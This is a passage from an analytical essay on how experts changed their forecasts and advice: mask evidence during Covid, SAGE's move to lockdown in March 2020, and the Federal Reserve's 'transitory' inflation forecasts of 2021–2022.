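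*Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 78 randomised trials of measures such as masks and handwashing for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Twelve compared surgical masks with no masks. In nine trials with 276,917 participants, mask groups had 5% less flu-like or Covid-like illness, with a range from 16% less to 9% more. In six trials that used laboratory tests, they had 1% more infections, with a range from 28% fewer to 42% more. Many of the trials predated Covid, and in many of them few people followed the advice.

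Commentators reported that the review had shown that masks don't work. Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (2023) called this "inaccurate and misleading", because the review had examined whether promoting masks slowed the spread of viruses, and the results were inconclusive. Cochrane apologised for the wording of its summary and tried to change it. In June 2024, after discussions with the reviewers, it decided not to change the text.

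Promoting masks may not get people to wear them. In *Effect of distributing locally produced cloth facemasks on COVID-19-like illness*, Nanque, Jensen and colleagues (2024) gave out cloth masks in Guinea-Bissau but observed almost the same level of mask use in the groups they compared. A trial like that can show that handing out masks achieves little, but not what would happen if people wore them.

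A Norwegian trial published in 2024 hasn't settled the argument either. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Face masks reduced the risk of respiratory infection* reports that 9% of people who wore masks developed respiratory symptoms, compared with 12% of those who didn't. But *Personal protective effect of wearing surgical face masks in public spaces* (Solberg, Fretheim and colleagues, 2024) found no significant effect on Covid itself. Participants reported their own symptoms and knew whether they had been wearing masks. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* observes that the benefit was largest among people who already believed that masks work, who might have been slower to attribute a sore throat to an infection.

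### No evidence of a benefit

"Masks don't work" follows from "we have no good evidence that masks work" only if researchers have done studies that would probably have found a benefit. In early 2020 they hadn't. When Cochrane reviewers rapidly updated their work on masks that year, they used 14 randomised trials. Only one tested whether masks worn by the public slowed the spread of a virus, and it wasn't about Covid. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* recounts that the reviewers concluded there was no firm evidence that masks worked, and asked for bigger trials.

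The Danish trial can show how much a negative result should change someone's beliefs. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that masks give the wearer a benefit of a given size and that they give none. They then learn only that a trial of this size found no statistically significant difference, which happens 95% of the time when there is no benefit.

| Benefit in question | Chance that the trial misses it | Belief before | Belief after |
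|---|---|---|---|
| Halves infections | 20% | 50% | 17% |
| Cuts infections by a fifth | 82% | 50% | 46% |
| Any size, but nobody has run a trial | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The trial is fairly strong evidence against masks halving the wearer's risk, but almost no evidence against them cutting it by a fifth. The full result slightly favours a cut of a fifth over no benefit, because fewer people in the mask group caught the virus. The last row of the table applied when Adams made his claim.

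Officials who must give advice before trials are finished can use the action threshold to decide. Suppose the expense and discomfort of a cloth mask amount to 1 unit of harm, and the mask prevents 20 units if masks work. Officials should then recommend cloth masks if the chance that masks work is above 5%. An official who puts that chance at 30% should recommend them, while still telling shoppers to leave surgical masks for nurses. If nobody has thought of cloth masks in February, the official will seem to have reversed position in April, even though their estimate hasn't changed.

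But this argument depends on an accurate estimate of the costs. Matthews pointed out that leading scientists had refused to recommend hydroxychloroquine, a cheap malaria drug, for Covid until they had trial results, and that the trials found harm and no benefit. He thought masks deserved the same caution. WHO listed several possible harms from masks, including contaminated hands and a false sense of security that would make people careless about keeping their distance. If such harms added 7 units to the cost of a mask, the threshold would rise from 5% to 40%, and the official whose estimate was 30% should not recommend masks.

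An untested drug is riskier than a cloth mask because it can poison people. The worry that masks would make people careless was reasonable in early 2020, but later evidence didn't support it. In Bangladesh, 29.2% of people in villages where masks were promoted kept their distance, compared with 24.1% in other villages. But Jefferson and colleagues found that trials had rarely measured the harms of masks, so a lack of evidence of harm should be interpreted as carefully as a lack of evidence of benefit.

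### The effect on trust

*COVID-19 and Masking Disparities* examined comments on the CDC's Facebook page and found that 74 posts (7%) expressed fury at the apparent contradiction in the advice on masks. These commenters had decided for themselves, from the start of the pandemic, that they needed a mask. Three times as many posts (21%) expressed agreement that cloth masks would protect others. People who comment on an agency's Facebook page aren't typical of the public, so these percentages don't show how many Americans were angry.

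*Evolving Face Mask Guidance During a Pandemic and Potential Harm* tracked American tweets about masks. After the April 2020 recommendation, the share of negative tweets rose by only about half a percentage point, and words associated with trust became less common. The share of negative tweets rose by 3.4 points when the CDC relaxed its advice on 13 May 2021. A negative tweet about masks may come from someone who dislikes wearing them but trusts the CDC as much as before.

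Interviews give a better idea of what bothered people. In *Face mask uptake in the absence of mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, several Swiss residents said in April 2020 that their government had called masks useless as an excuse for not having enough. Some were no longer sure whether masks helped at all. A participant in *Canadian public perceptions and experiences with information during the COVID-19 pandemic* complained that officials had first discouraged masks and then encouraged them, with "no explanation as to why". The CDC did explain, in the first paragraph of its new advice, what it had learned about the virus, but it didn't say what had been wrong with the claim that masks were ineffective.

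*Public views of coronavirus science and scientists* reports a November 2020 survey in which fewer people said they trusted coronavirus science "a lot" than said they had done so in March. However, the March figure depends on participants' memory of how they had felt eight months earlier. None of these studies can separate the effect of the reversal in mask advice from the effects of lockdowns, deaths and political arguments over the same period.

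Officials can also lose trust by refusing to change. In Finland, the share of people who thought the health ministry was managing the crisis well fell during the pandemic before recovering. *Trust in scientific institutions and experts during the first 2 years* suggests that one reason for the fall was the government's reluctance to recommend masks in autumn 2020, when the ministry and the national health institute were contradicting each other. Trust in the institute rose over the first two years of the pandemic.

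## Britain's turn to lockdown in March 2020

Over about ten days in March 2020, the British government went from slowing the spread of Covid to ordering people to stay at home. Its scientific advisers recorded their estimates at each meeting, so observers can check which forecasts changed and when.

The advisers met as the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Baroness Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry into Britain's handling of the pandemic, explains in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025) that SAGE gives ministers a consensus view of the science and leaves policy to them.

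### From slowing the virus to stopping it

At first the government wanted mitigation, which means slowing the epidemic so that hospitals can cope. Under this approach, infections keep spreading until so many people are immune that the epidemic dies down. The alternative, suppression, means reducing contact enough that each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so case numbers fall.

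SAGE was wary of suppression as late as Friday 13 March. According to the *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), the committee agreed unanimously that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. Members wanted households with a sick member to isolate "as soon as practically possible", but expected only minor gains from starting early. They had also learned that Britain had more cases than they had thought, because the modellers' figures were five to seven days old. They warned that the planned measures might not reduce demand on hospitals enough.

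On Monday 16 March, *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) put numbers on that warning. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, was a member of SAGE. His team simulated how the virus would spread through households, schools, workplaces and the wider community.

| Policy | Deaths in Great Britain | Peak demand for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity |
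| Best mitigation | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Strongest suppression | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years | Within capacity |

The best mitigation strategy combined isolation of people with symptoms, quarantine for their households and distancing by the over-70s. The strongest suppression strategy extended distancing to everyone and closed schools and universities. The number of deaths under the suppression strategy depended on how many new intensive care cases a week it would take for the government to impose restrictions.

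On 16 March, Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy. The same day, the government advised people to keep their distance, isolate if they had symptoms and quarantine if someone in their household did. On 23 March, it made staying at home compulsory.

The advisers still expected a second peak. Ferguson and colleagues also predicted that infections would rebound when restrictions ended, and a second wave came that autumn. They estimated that distancing would be needed at least two-thirds of the time until there was a vaccine. But mitigation now looked so deadly that a second peak seemed the smaller danger.

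### Too few beds

Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had reached their conclusion only "in the last few days". Patients in Italy and Britain had needed more intensive care than expected, and the team now predicted twice the demand that earlier planning had assumed. The National Health Service (NHS) was also becoming more certain about how many extra beds it could provide.

The higher estimate of demand can't explain the reversal by itself. If the best mitigation would have needed eight times the available beds, it would have needed four times the available beds on the old assumption, which would still have overwhelmed hospitals. Earlier planners must have either expected the NHS to find far more beds than it could or failed to compare demand with capacity properly. On 13 March SAGE was still asking the NHS to tell its modellers how much critical care capacity it had. Nobody could have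 known in February exactly how many patients would need a bed, but the NHS could have estimated how many beds it would have.

The conclusion depended less on the death rate. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die, with a plausible range from 0.4% to 1.4%. Even at 0.4%, about 110,000 people would have died under the best mitigation.

### How long the government had

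The shortage of beds was a reason to abandon mitigation, and the growth rate determined how quickly the government had to do it. Cases that double every five days grow 8-fold in 15 days, while cases that double every three days grow 32-fold. Mistaking one doubling time for the other therefore makes a forecast wrong by a factor of 4 after 15 days and 16 after 30.

According to the *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020), Britain had 87 Covid cases in intensive care on 17 March. Ferguson and colleagues put intensive care capacity at about 5,000 beds, including emergency expansion. The number of patients would have to double almost six times to fill them. New restrictions take two to three weeks to reduce intensive care admissions, because people who need a bed have usually been infected for some time. To be safe, a government should impose restrictions three weeks before the beds run out.

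| Doubling time | Growth in 15 days | Beds full | Last day to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 32-fold | About 4 April | About 14 March |
| 4 days | 13-fold | About 9 April | About 19 March |
| 5 days | 8-fold | About 15 April | About 25 March |
| 7 days | 4-fold | About 27 April | About 6 April |

This simplified calculation treats the 87 cases as occupied beds, assumes every bed is available to Covid patients, and ignores the measures of 16 March. Still, the government would have had until 25 March to act if cases doubled every five days, but if they doubled every three days, the deadline would have passed before anyone counted the 87 cases.

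A small error about the virus is enough to make that difference. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others, and that this would take 6.5 days on average, which implies a doubling time of about five days. If each person infects 3 others instead, cases double about every four days.

### When the estimate changed

SAGE's estimate of growth changed later than its estimate of how many cases there were. The next table draws on SAGE's minutes, including the *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020), and on SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), from SAGE's modelling subgroup. Two of the figures come from the journalist Peston (2020), in *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?*

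| Date | Who gave the estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Ferguson and colleagues | 5 days |
| 17 March | Ferguson, to Peston | 4.3 days |
| 18 March | SAGE | 5 to 7 days |
| 20 March | SPI-M-O | 3 to 5 days, for intensive care cases |
| 23 March | SAGE | 3 to 4 days, for intensive care patients |
| 27 March | Michael Gove, a minister | 3 to 4 days |

On 17 March, a member of SAGE gave a journalist a shorter estimate of the doubling time than SAGE recorded the next day. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson put the true doubling time, in hindsight, at between 3.7 and 4.2 days. He said that SAGE and its modellers had delayed confirming some important estimates because they wanted comparable results from several independent groups. That practice protects ministers from one team's mistakes, but if cases double every four days, they multiply by 2.4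 during a five-day wait for confirmation.

Accounts conflict about when SAGE recognised the faster growth. The BBC reported that by 13 March SAGE had realised the virus was spreading much more quickly than it had thought. The minutes of that day record only that there were more cases, and that Britain was still on "broadly the same epidemic trajectory". In a letter to the Inquiry, published on the blog julesandjames (2023), the modeller James Annan complained that testimony by Patrick Vallance, who chaired SAGE, contradicted documents from the time, mainly about the doubling time. The minutes of 18 March partly support him, because SAGE's official estimate of the doubling time hadn't yet fallen.

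Modellers can easily mistake faster growth for a larger epidemic. Suppose they expect cases to double every five days, and so to quadruple in ten, but find 10 times as many. The epidemic could be about a week further along than they thought, or it could be doubling every three days. Moving the forecast forward a week is enough in the first case, but in the second the forecast will be too low again ten days later. On 13 March SAGE attributed its surprise to the delay in the data and kept its growth rate, and a week later the intensive care figures surprised it again.

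Even those figures were ambiguous. SPI-M-O warned that infections caught in hospital might be driving up intensive care cases, so the rise might not reflect spread in the general population. It thought each infected person was probably infecting more than 2.4 others, and couldn't rule out more than 3. By 23 March SAGE's estimate was 2.6 to 2.8.

### Whether people would comply

Before the lockdown, some people in government worried that the public would tire of restrictions, and that starting too early might therefore waste their cooperation. Wood (2020), in *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’*, reported that this worry had delayed the lockdown, although Robert West, one of the government's behavioural science advisers, said that no such effect existed in his field. SAGE noted on 13 March that the evidence was weak and that difficulty in keeping up a behaviour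 was no reason for delay. Hallett found that several behavioural teams worked in different parts of government and that nobody was clearly accountable for the advice on fatigue, so it is hard to say whose forecast this was.

After 16 March, officials had to work out whether advice alone would change people's behaviour enough. An error of 0.3 in the estimate of how many others each infected person would normally infect could change the answer. If the number is 2.4, people have to cut infectious contacts by 58% to stop the epidemic growing. If it is 2.7, they have to cut them by 63%. If advice achieves a 60% cut, each infected person infects 0.96 others in the first case and 1.08 in the second, so the epidemic shrinks in the first and grows in the second.

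The evidence on behaviour was mixed. SAGE heard on 23 March that the number of people passing through London's transport hubs had fallen by 80% to 90% over the weekend, but that the number in the city's parks had trebled since the measures began. Surveys showed large changes in behaviour but did not measure how many contacts people still had.

Ministers chose a compulsory lockdown without a forecast of how much it would add to the advice they had already given. SPI-M-O wrote on 20 March that it was "not possible to meaningfully model" further measures, because it knew too little about the epidemic or the effect of the existing ones. It did expect London to run out of intensive care capacity by the end of the month, even if the government acted that day. SAGE had said that reliable data on the 16 March measures would take two to three weeks. Cases could grow 11-fold in two weeks if they doubled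 every four days, so ministers had good reason not to wait.

### What officials could have known earlier

In an extract from his book, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), SAGE member Jeremy Farrar argued that the information available by the end of January "should have set off the loudest of sirens". Farrar was writing with hindsight, but there were also warnings at the time. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), dated 2 March, reported that the virus was probably already spreading steadily within the UK.

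The likely scale of the deaths wasn't new either. According to the BBC's report of Hallett's statement, the government's "reasonable worst-case scenario" already assumed that up to 80% of the population could be infected. With about 65 million people in Great Britain and a death rate of 0.9%, that implies about 470,000 deaths, close to the figure in Report 9. But the scenario had no probability attached, so a minister who thought it 1% likely and one who thought it 50% likely could both have approved it for planning.

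On 18 March SAGE judged that the UK was two to four weeks behind Italy and that cases were growing at the same rate. Italy's hospitals were therefore a good guide to what Britain's would face, but the timing was uncertain. If cases double every five days, a country four weeks behind Italy has about a seventh as many cases as a country two weeks behind. Britain had too few tests to tell how far behind it was. On 13 March it had stopped testing in the community so that hospital patients and health workers could get results sooner, which left it with even less information about how widely the virus was spreading.

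### The Inquiry's verdict

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published Hallett's findings on 20 November 2025. Its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarises the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". According to the Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by 13 March that only slowing the virus risked overwhelming hospitals, and the lockdown should have started a week earlier. The Inquiry rejected the criticism that the governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March, but blamed them for leaving themselves no other choice. In her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, Hallett said that she didn't advocate lockdowns, and that earlier restrictions might have made this one shorter or unnecessary.

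The Inquiry also cited modelling in which locking down on or just after 16 March led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, a 48% reduction. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, who led the Cochrane review of masks, accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as fact. The figure came from Ferguson's team at Imperial College, so it isn't an independent check on the team's advice in March 2020.

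Simple arithmetic gives a larger effect. If cases double every four days, they grow 3.4-fold in a week, so locking down a week earlier might have prevented about 70% of the deaths. A reduction of 48% implies that infections only about doubled during that week, presumably because people had already begun to stay at home. The better these voluntary measures worked, the fewer lives an earlier compulsory lockdown would have saved, so the estimate depends on how effective the model assumes they were. Nobody can check that estimate directly, because the earlier lockdown never took place.

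The estimate also covers only the first wave. The BBC notes that the Inquiry didn't claim an earlier lockdown would have reduced the UK's total death toll, which reached 227,000 by 2023. Ferguson and colleagues had predicted that, without a vaccine, more successful suppression would lead to a larger later epidemic because fewer people would be immune. Some of the 23,000 might therefore have died in a later wave, though others would have lived long enough to be vaccinated.

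Dominic Cummings, who was Boris Johnson's chief adviser, accused the Inquiry of hiding that scientists had been "completely wrong" on most of the big questions. The Inquiry had criticised his conduct, so he had a reason to shift the blame, but the minutes partly support him. SAGE underestimated the growth rate and was slow to correct its estimate. The BBC also reports that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, didn't want Britain to be the first country to give up containing the virus, which the Inquiry called the wrong approach. That was as much a policy judgement as a scientific one.

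Ministers made their own mistakes. Johnson was too optimistic early in the year, and the health department gave misleading assurances that the country was prepared. The Inquiry also found that the government hadn't given SAGE clear objectives. Scientists can estimate how many people will die under each policy, but ministers have to decide how much economic and social damage to accept to prevent those deaths. Ferguson and colleagues expressly left ethics and economics out of their report, so ministers couldn't have decided whether to lock down from its forecasts alone, even if those had been perfect.

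## The Federal Reserve and "transitory" inflation, 2021–2022

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes its officials' forecasts every three months in the same format, so its change of mind about inflation left a better numerical record than Britain's turn to lockdown or any of the AI cases. For months in 2021 its chair, Jerome Powell, argued that prices were rising mainly for "transitory" reasons. On 30 November he told senators that it was "probably a good time to retire that word". By the end of 2022 the Fed had raised its main interest rate from almost zero to about 4.4%.

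### The forecasts and the word

The forecasters are the Fed's board members and regional bank presidents, 18 people in 2021. Each submits the inflation figure they consider most likely, and the Fed publishes the median. Inflation here means the rise in the prices consumers pay from the last quarter of one year to the last quarter of the next. The Fed's target is 2%. The interest rate is the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans.

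The figures for March 2021 come from HSBC's *Fed lifts economic outlook but no policy change in sight* (2021). The later forecasts come from the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021) and its editions for December 2021, June 2022 and December 2022. Statisticians have since revised the inflation outcomes, so the figures in the last row are rounded.

| Date of forecast | Inflation in 2021 | Inflation in 2022 | Interest rate, end of 2022 |
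|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| June 2021 | 3.4% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| September 2021 | 4.2% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| *30 November 2021* | *Powell drops "transitory"* | | |
| December 2021 | 5.3% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| March 2022 | – | 4.3% | 1.9% |
| June 2022 | – | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| September 2022 | – | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| December 2022 | – | 5.6% | 4.4% |
| Outcome | Just under 6% | Just under 6% | 4.4% |

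The inflation columns come close to showing what officials believe about inflation. The interest rate column is closer to a planned position, because each official writes down the rate they think would be appropriate, which may not be the rate they expect the Fed to set.

The table also shows how "transitory" officials expected inflation to be. Between March and December 2021, they raised their forecast for 2021 by 2.9 percentage points but their forecast for 2022 by only 0.6, about a fifth as much.

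The word "transitory" was much harder to check. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2021), published in July, attributed the rise in prices partly to bottlenecks and "other largely transitory factors" without saying how long these would last. In Rev's *Janet Yellen & Jerome Powell Testimony on Economy Full Hearing Transcript* (2021), Powell explains that many people took the word to mean short-lived, while the Fed meant that the episode wouldn't leave inflation permanently higher. The Fed's meaning set no time limit, so even four years of 6% inflation could fit it.

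Powell stopped calling inflation "transitory" before his colleagues sharply raised their forecasts. On the day he dropped the word, Powell (2021), in *Coronavirus and CARES Act*, told senators that the pressure on prices would "linger well into next year", but that most forecasters still expected inflation to fall significantly. Two weeks later, Fed officials' median forecast for 2022 inflation was only 2.6%. The big change came in March 2022, when the median rose by 1.7 points and even the lowest individual forecast, 3.7%, was above December's highest, 3.2%. Dating the Fed's change of belief from Powell's remark would therefore put it about three months too early.

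In June 2021, Fed officials' median forecast for 2022 inflation was at least 3.5 percentage points too low, while the Fed put the typical error in a forecast for the following year at 1 point. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance of inflation exceeding a forecast by that much is about 1 in 4,000. But all 18 officials said they were more uncertain than usual, and 13 thought inflation was more likely to be above their forecast than below it. If they expected errors twice as large as usual, the chance was about 1 in 25. They didn't publish how much more uncertain they were, so nobody can tell which figure is closer to what they believed.

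### Revisions that keep going the same way

Suppose new evidence justifies raising an inflation forecast from 2% to 4%, but a cautious forecaster closes only half the remaining gap each quarter. The forecast goes to 3%, then 3.5%, then 3.75%, and anyone who has seen the first revision can predict the next two. A rational forecaster's revisions shouldn't be predictable on average, because the current forecast should already include any change the forecaster expects (the martingale property).

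Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, built a test on this idea. A simple version takes many pairs of successive revisions to the same forecast, calls the earlier one r₁ and the later one r₂, and finds the value of b that best fits

r₂ = b × r₁

If forecasters absorb news at once, b should be about zero. If they absorb it too slowly, b is positive, as in the example above, where it is 0.5. If they overreact and then retreat, b is negative. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of them. Some of those forecasts presumably responded to the same events, so the tests aren't all independent, but that result is still hard to attribute to luck.

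The Fed's forecast for 2022 shows the same pattern. Its seven revisions were +0.1, +0.1, +0.4, +1.7, +0.9, +0.2 and +0.2, and the best-fitting b is about 0.6. AIER, an American economic research institute, pointed out after the December 2022 meeting that the Fed had raised its inflation projection every quarter since June 2020. Powell had already told Senator Mike Crapo in November 2021 that the expected end of the episode had been pushed back repeatedly. A forecaster who has revised in the same direction several times should usually move the next forecast further than the latest news alone seems to require.

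Still, seven revisions of one forecast can't establish that the Fed was slow. About nine-tenths of b comes from the jump of March 2022 and the revisions on either side of it. Several new shocks also worsened the outlook. The Delta variant disrupted supply chains in the summer of 2021, Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and China locked down cities that spring. If each of three surprises was as likely to lower inflation as to raise it, all three would push the forecast in the same direction one time in four, and even a perfectly rational forecaster would then have revised in the same direction each time.

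Nordhaus's method requires many episodes because bad luck in one should be offset by good luck in others. People study 2021 and 2022 because the forecasts went so badly, so the period is an unrepresentative sample of the Fed's forecasts. Senator John Kennedy told Powell that his advisers had about as much credibility as late-night psychic hotlines, according to Fox Business' *Powell admits Fed got it wrong on inflation*, but it would take a long record of misses to support that verdict.

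The Fed asks officials for the most likely outcome, but the martingale property applies to the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose an official in June 2021 saw a 70% chance of 2.1% inflation in 2022 and a 30% chance of 5%. The most likely figure is 2.1%, but the average is about 3%. If the chance of high inflation then rose steadily to 60%, the average would climb to 3.8%, while the published forecast would stay at 2.1% and then jump to 5% once that chance passed 50%. The 13 officials who saw more risk on the upside had averages above the figures they submitted, so they could have expected their published forecasts to be too low on average without making any mistake. This accounts for some of the upward drift, but only a very lopsided set of possibilities could account for all of it.

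The direction of the revisions is more suspicious than their size. The squared revisions from June 2021 onwards sum to about 4, while a typical error of 1 point implies a variance of 1, so under Augenblick and Rabin's rule there was four times too much movement. But if officials expected errors twice as large as usual, the variance is also 4, and the amount of movement is about right.

### Slow averages and jumpy individuals

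*Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) examined a much larger body of forecasts than the Fed's, comparing revisions of average forecasts with the errors that remained afterwards. If an average forecast has just risen and the outcome is usually higher still, the average rose too little. The paper found widespread evidence of this slow adjustment among professional forecasters and other groups, in both American and international data.

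An average forecast can adjust slowly even when everyone who updates does so correctly. Suppose evidence justifies a move from 2% to 4%, but only half the forecasters look at it each quarter. Those who look go straight to 4% and the rest stay at 2%, so the average rises to 3%. Next quarter, half of the remaining forecasters move to 4%, and the average rises to 3.5%. This is exactly how the cautious forecaster in the earlier example behaved.

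Individual forecasters may even be overreacting. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) applied Coibion and Gorodnichenko's method to individuals and found that they typically moved too far in response to news, while the consensus still moved too little. In the imaginary group, if the half who see the evidence overshoot to 4.4%, the average is only 3.2%, still well below 4%.

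Fuhrer disagrees about individuals. In a 2018 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, he examined individual answers to American and European surveys of professional forecasters and to an American survey of consumers. He found that people significantly underreacted to new information and that their forecasts seemed anchored to a long-run average. If he is right, average forecasts change slowly simply because individual forecasts do. The finding about averages holds either way, but an economist who knows only that a group revised too slowly can't tell whether its members should respond more or less strongly to new information.

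The idea that news spreads slowly from person to person doesn't fit the Fed very well. Its officials see the same data, meet eight times a year and get staff forecasts before meetings. In June 2021 their inflation forecasts for 2022 ranged from 1.6% to 2.5%, and even the highest was less than half of actual inflation. If only some officials had absorbed the news, the forecasts should have been much further apart. The Fed warns that the differences between officials' forecasts are much smaller than the usual forecast errors. Because the eighteen officials had the same briefings and gave similar numbers, their forecasts are closer to one opinion than to eighteen, and that opinion changed all at once in March 2022.

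### Why the forecasts were too low

Powell told Kennedy that the Fed had failed to predict the supply-side problems, and that this was why "all of the professional forecasters had much lower inflation projections". In June 2022, he said that supply constraints had been "larger and longer lasting than anticipated" and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine was also raising the price of petrol and food (Federal Reserve, *Chair Powell's Press Conference*, 2022).

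The war in Ukraine doesn't explain the first year of errors, because the Fed's forecast for 2021 inflation had more than doubled before the war began. It also doesn't explain most of the jump in the March 2022 forecast. The Fed's forecast for core inflation rose nearly as much, and core inflation excludes food and energy, the prices the war affected most directly.

| Change in the forecast for 2022 | All prices | Without food and energy |
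|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2022 | +1.7 points | +1.4 points |
| March to June 2022 | +0.9 points | +0.2 points |
| June to December 2022 | +0.4 points | +0.5 points |

Food and energy account for most of the revision between March and June, as one would expect from the war, since Russia and Ukraine are both large grain exporters and Russia also exports a lot of fuel. But over the whole year the forecast excluding food and energy rose by 2.1 points, compared with 3 points for all prices. Expensive fuel eventually raises other prices too, so the table understates the effect of the war, but probably not by enough to explain a rise of 1.4 points within weeks of the invasion. Powell had already told senators in November 2021 that price increases had spread much more broadly across the economy.

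A second explanation is that officials relied on a model in which inflation returns to about 2% unless something keeps pushing it away. Inflation had been at or below 2% in every year from 2016 to 2020, which supported this model. In all eight rounds of forecasts in 2021 and 2022, the median forecast for the most distant year was between 2.0% and 2.3%, however high current inflation was. The Fed may not be unusual in this. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) found that the bank's forecasts were too high or too low depending on the state of the economy, so outsiders could have anticipated its errors.

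The distant forecasts are more reasonable than they look, because each official assumes that the Fed will set interest rates appropriately. An official who thinks high inflation will last can still forecast 2% inflation in three years by also forecasting an interest rate high enough to achieve it. Officials' change of belief therefore appeared partly in their interest rate forecasts. In March 2021 the median official expected 2.1% inflation in 2023, with an interest rate of 0.1% at the end of that year. By December 2022 the median forecasts for 2023 were 3.1% inflation and a year-end rate of 5.1%. Officials had learned that bringing inflation back down would take longer than they had thought and require interest rates 5 percentage points higher.

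The Fed had also made promises that were difficult to withdraw. In August 2020 it adopted a strategy of letting inflation run moderately above 2% for a while after it had been too low. In Rev's *Fed Chair Jerome Powell Press Conference Transcript June 16* (2021), Powell repeats that the Fed expected to keep its rate near zero until the labour market reached maximum employment and inflation had risen to 2% and was on track to exceed it moderately for some time. Senator Pat Toomey complained in November that the strategy had weakened the Fed's commitment to stable prices. Powell conceded that inflation had clearly met the Fed's condition, but said there was "still ground to cover" on employment.

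Bond purchases caused a further delay. The Fed had been buying $120 billion of bonds a month to hold down long-term interest rates, according to Treasury & Risk's *Fed Keeps Zero-Rate Outlook* (2021), and it wanted to stop buying before it raised its own rate. Under the timetable it announced in early November, purchases would have continued until the following June. So even if an official became alarmed in October, the Fed would still have been stimulating the economy months later. In June 2021, 11 of the 18 officials still wanted a rate near zero at the end of 2022, but by December 2021 none did.

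These promises help explain why the Fed acted late, but they can't explain the low inflation forecasts. Low interest rates tend to raise inflation, so an official who expected the Fed to keep its promises had a reason to forecast higher inflation. The low forecasts do help explain the promises, because a promise to keep rates near zero looks safe only to people who expect inflation to stay low.

Some officials may have published lower inflation forecasts than they believed, for fear of unsettling markets. In 2013 long-term interest rates rose sharply after Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, suggested that the Fed might slow its bond purchases. That is a good reason to give notice of a policy change, but hardly a reason to publish a forecast one doesn't believe. There is little evidence that officials did so. By Powell's account, private forecasters' estimates were also too low, even though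 they don't have to worry about calming markets, but he had an obvious interest in pointing that out.

The timing of Powell's remark also raises the suspicion that politics may have influenced it. Bloomberg's *Jerome Powell Ditches 'Transitory' Tag, Paves Way for Rate Hike* (2021) notes that President Biden had chosen him for a second term only the week before. Treasury & Risk's *Powell Weighs Earlier End to Bond Tapering* (2021) calls the change an unusual pivot, a few weeks after the Fed had set the pace for reducing its bond purchases. It adds that senators of both parties wanted stronger action on inflation, which gave him political backing before they voted on his appointment.

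Two facts count against reading this as strategic repositioning. First, three other officials, Christopher Waller, Mary Daly and Raphael Bostic, had said they would consider reducing purchases faster if the economy stayed strong, and none of them was waiting for a confirmation vote. Second, if Powell and his colleagues had been hiding their alarm until his job was safe, the inflation forecasts they submitted two weeks later, which the Fed publishes without names, should have been much higher than 2.6%. His renomination may have affected when he changed his language, but it is much less likely to have affected what he expected.

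### The defence from what happened next

Inflation did come down, with less harm to growth and employment than the Fed had expected. In December 2022, the median Fed official predicted that the economy would grow by only 0.5% in 2023 and unemployment would rise to 4.6%. A year later, the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2024) put 2023 growth at 2.6%. Unemployment stayed below 4% and inflation fell below 3%.

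Defenders of "transitory" argue that this shows the original diagnosis was right. Raising interest rates usually reduces inflation by weakening demand, which puts people out of work. If inflation halved while unemployment hardly moved, much of the inflation probably came from shortages that ended as supply recovered. The claim also did fairly well by Powell's own definition, that the episode wouldn't leave inflation permanently higher, although inflation was still somewhat above 2% in 2024 and 2025.

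But the defence supports the diagnosis much better than it supports the forecast. In March 2021 officials had predicted 2% inflation in 2022 with interest rates near zero. Inflation came down only after another year at nearly 6% and an increase in rates to more than 5%. Nobody can observe what would have happened without that increase. Lower inflation also didn't bring prices back down. The March 2021 forecasts implied that prices would rise by 4.4% over two years, but by the Fed's later estimates they rose by about 11%. A household that budgeted using the Fed's forecast would have found prices on average about 6.5% higher than it expected.

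In August 2025, the Fed finished a review of its strategy and dropped its commitment to follow low inflation with a period of moderately higher inflation. It went back to aiming for 2% regardless of past inflation. It also stopped defining its employment goal in terms of "shortfalls" from maximum employment, which had discouraged it from raising rates merely because unemployment was low. In a similar episode, officials would now have fewer commitments to abandon before they could act. The new strategy would help less if they again failed to see the inflation coming, because it governs how the Fed responds to forecasts, and the same officials and models still produce those forecasts.

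## Credit ratings of mortgage securities, 2007–2008

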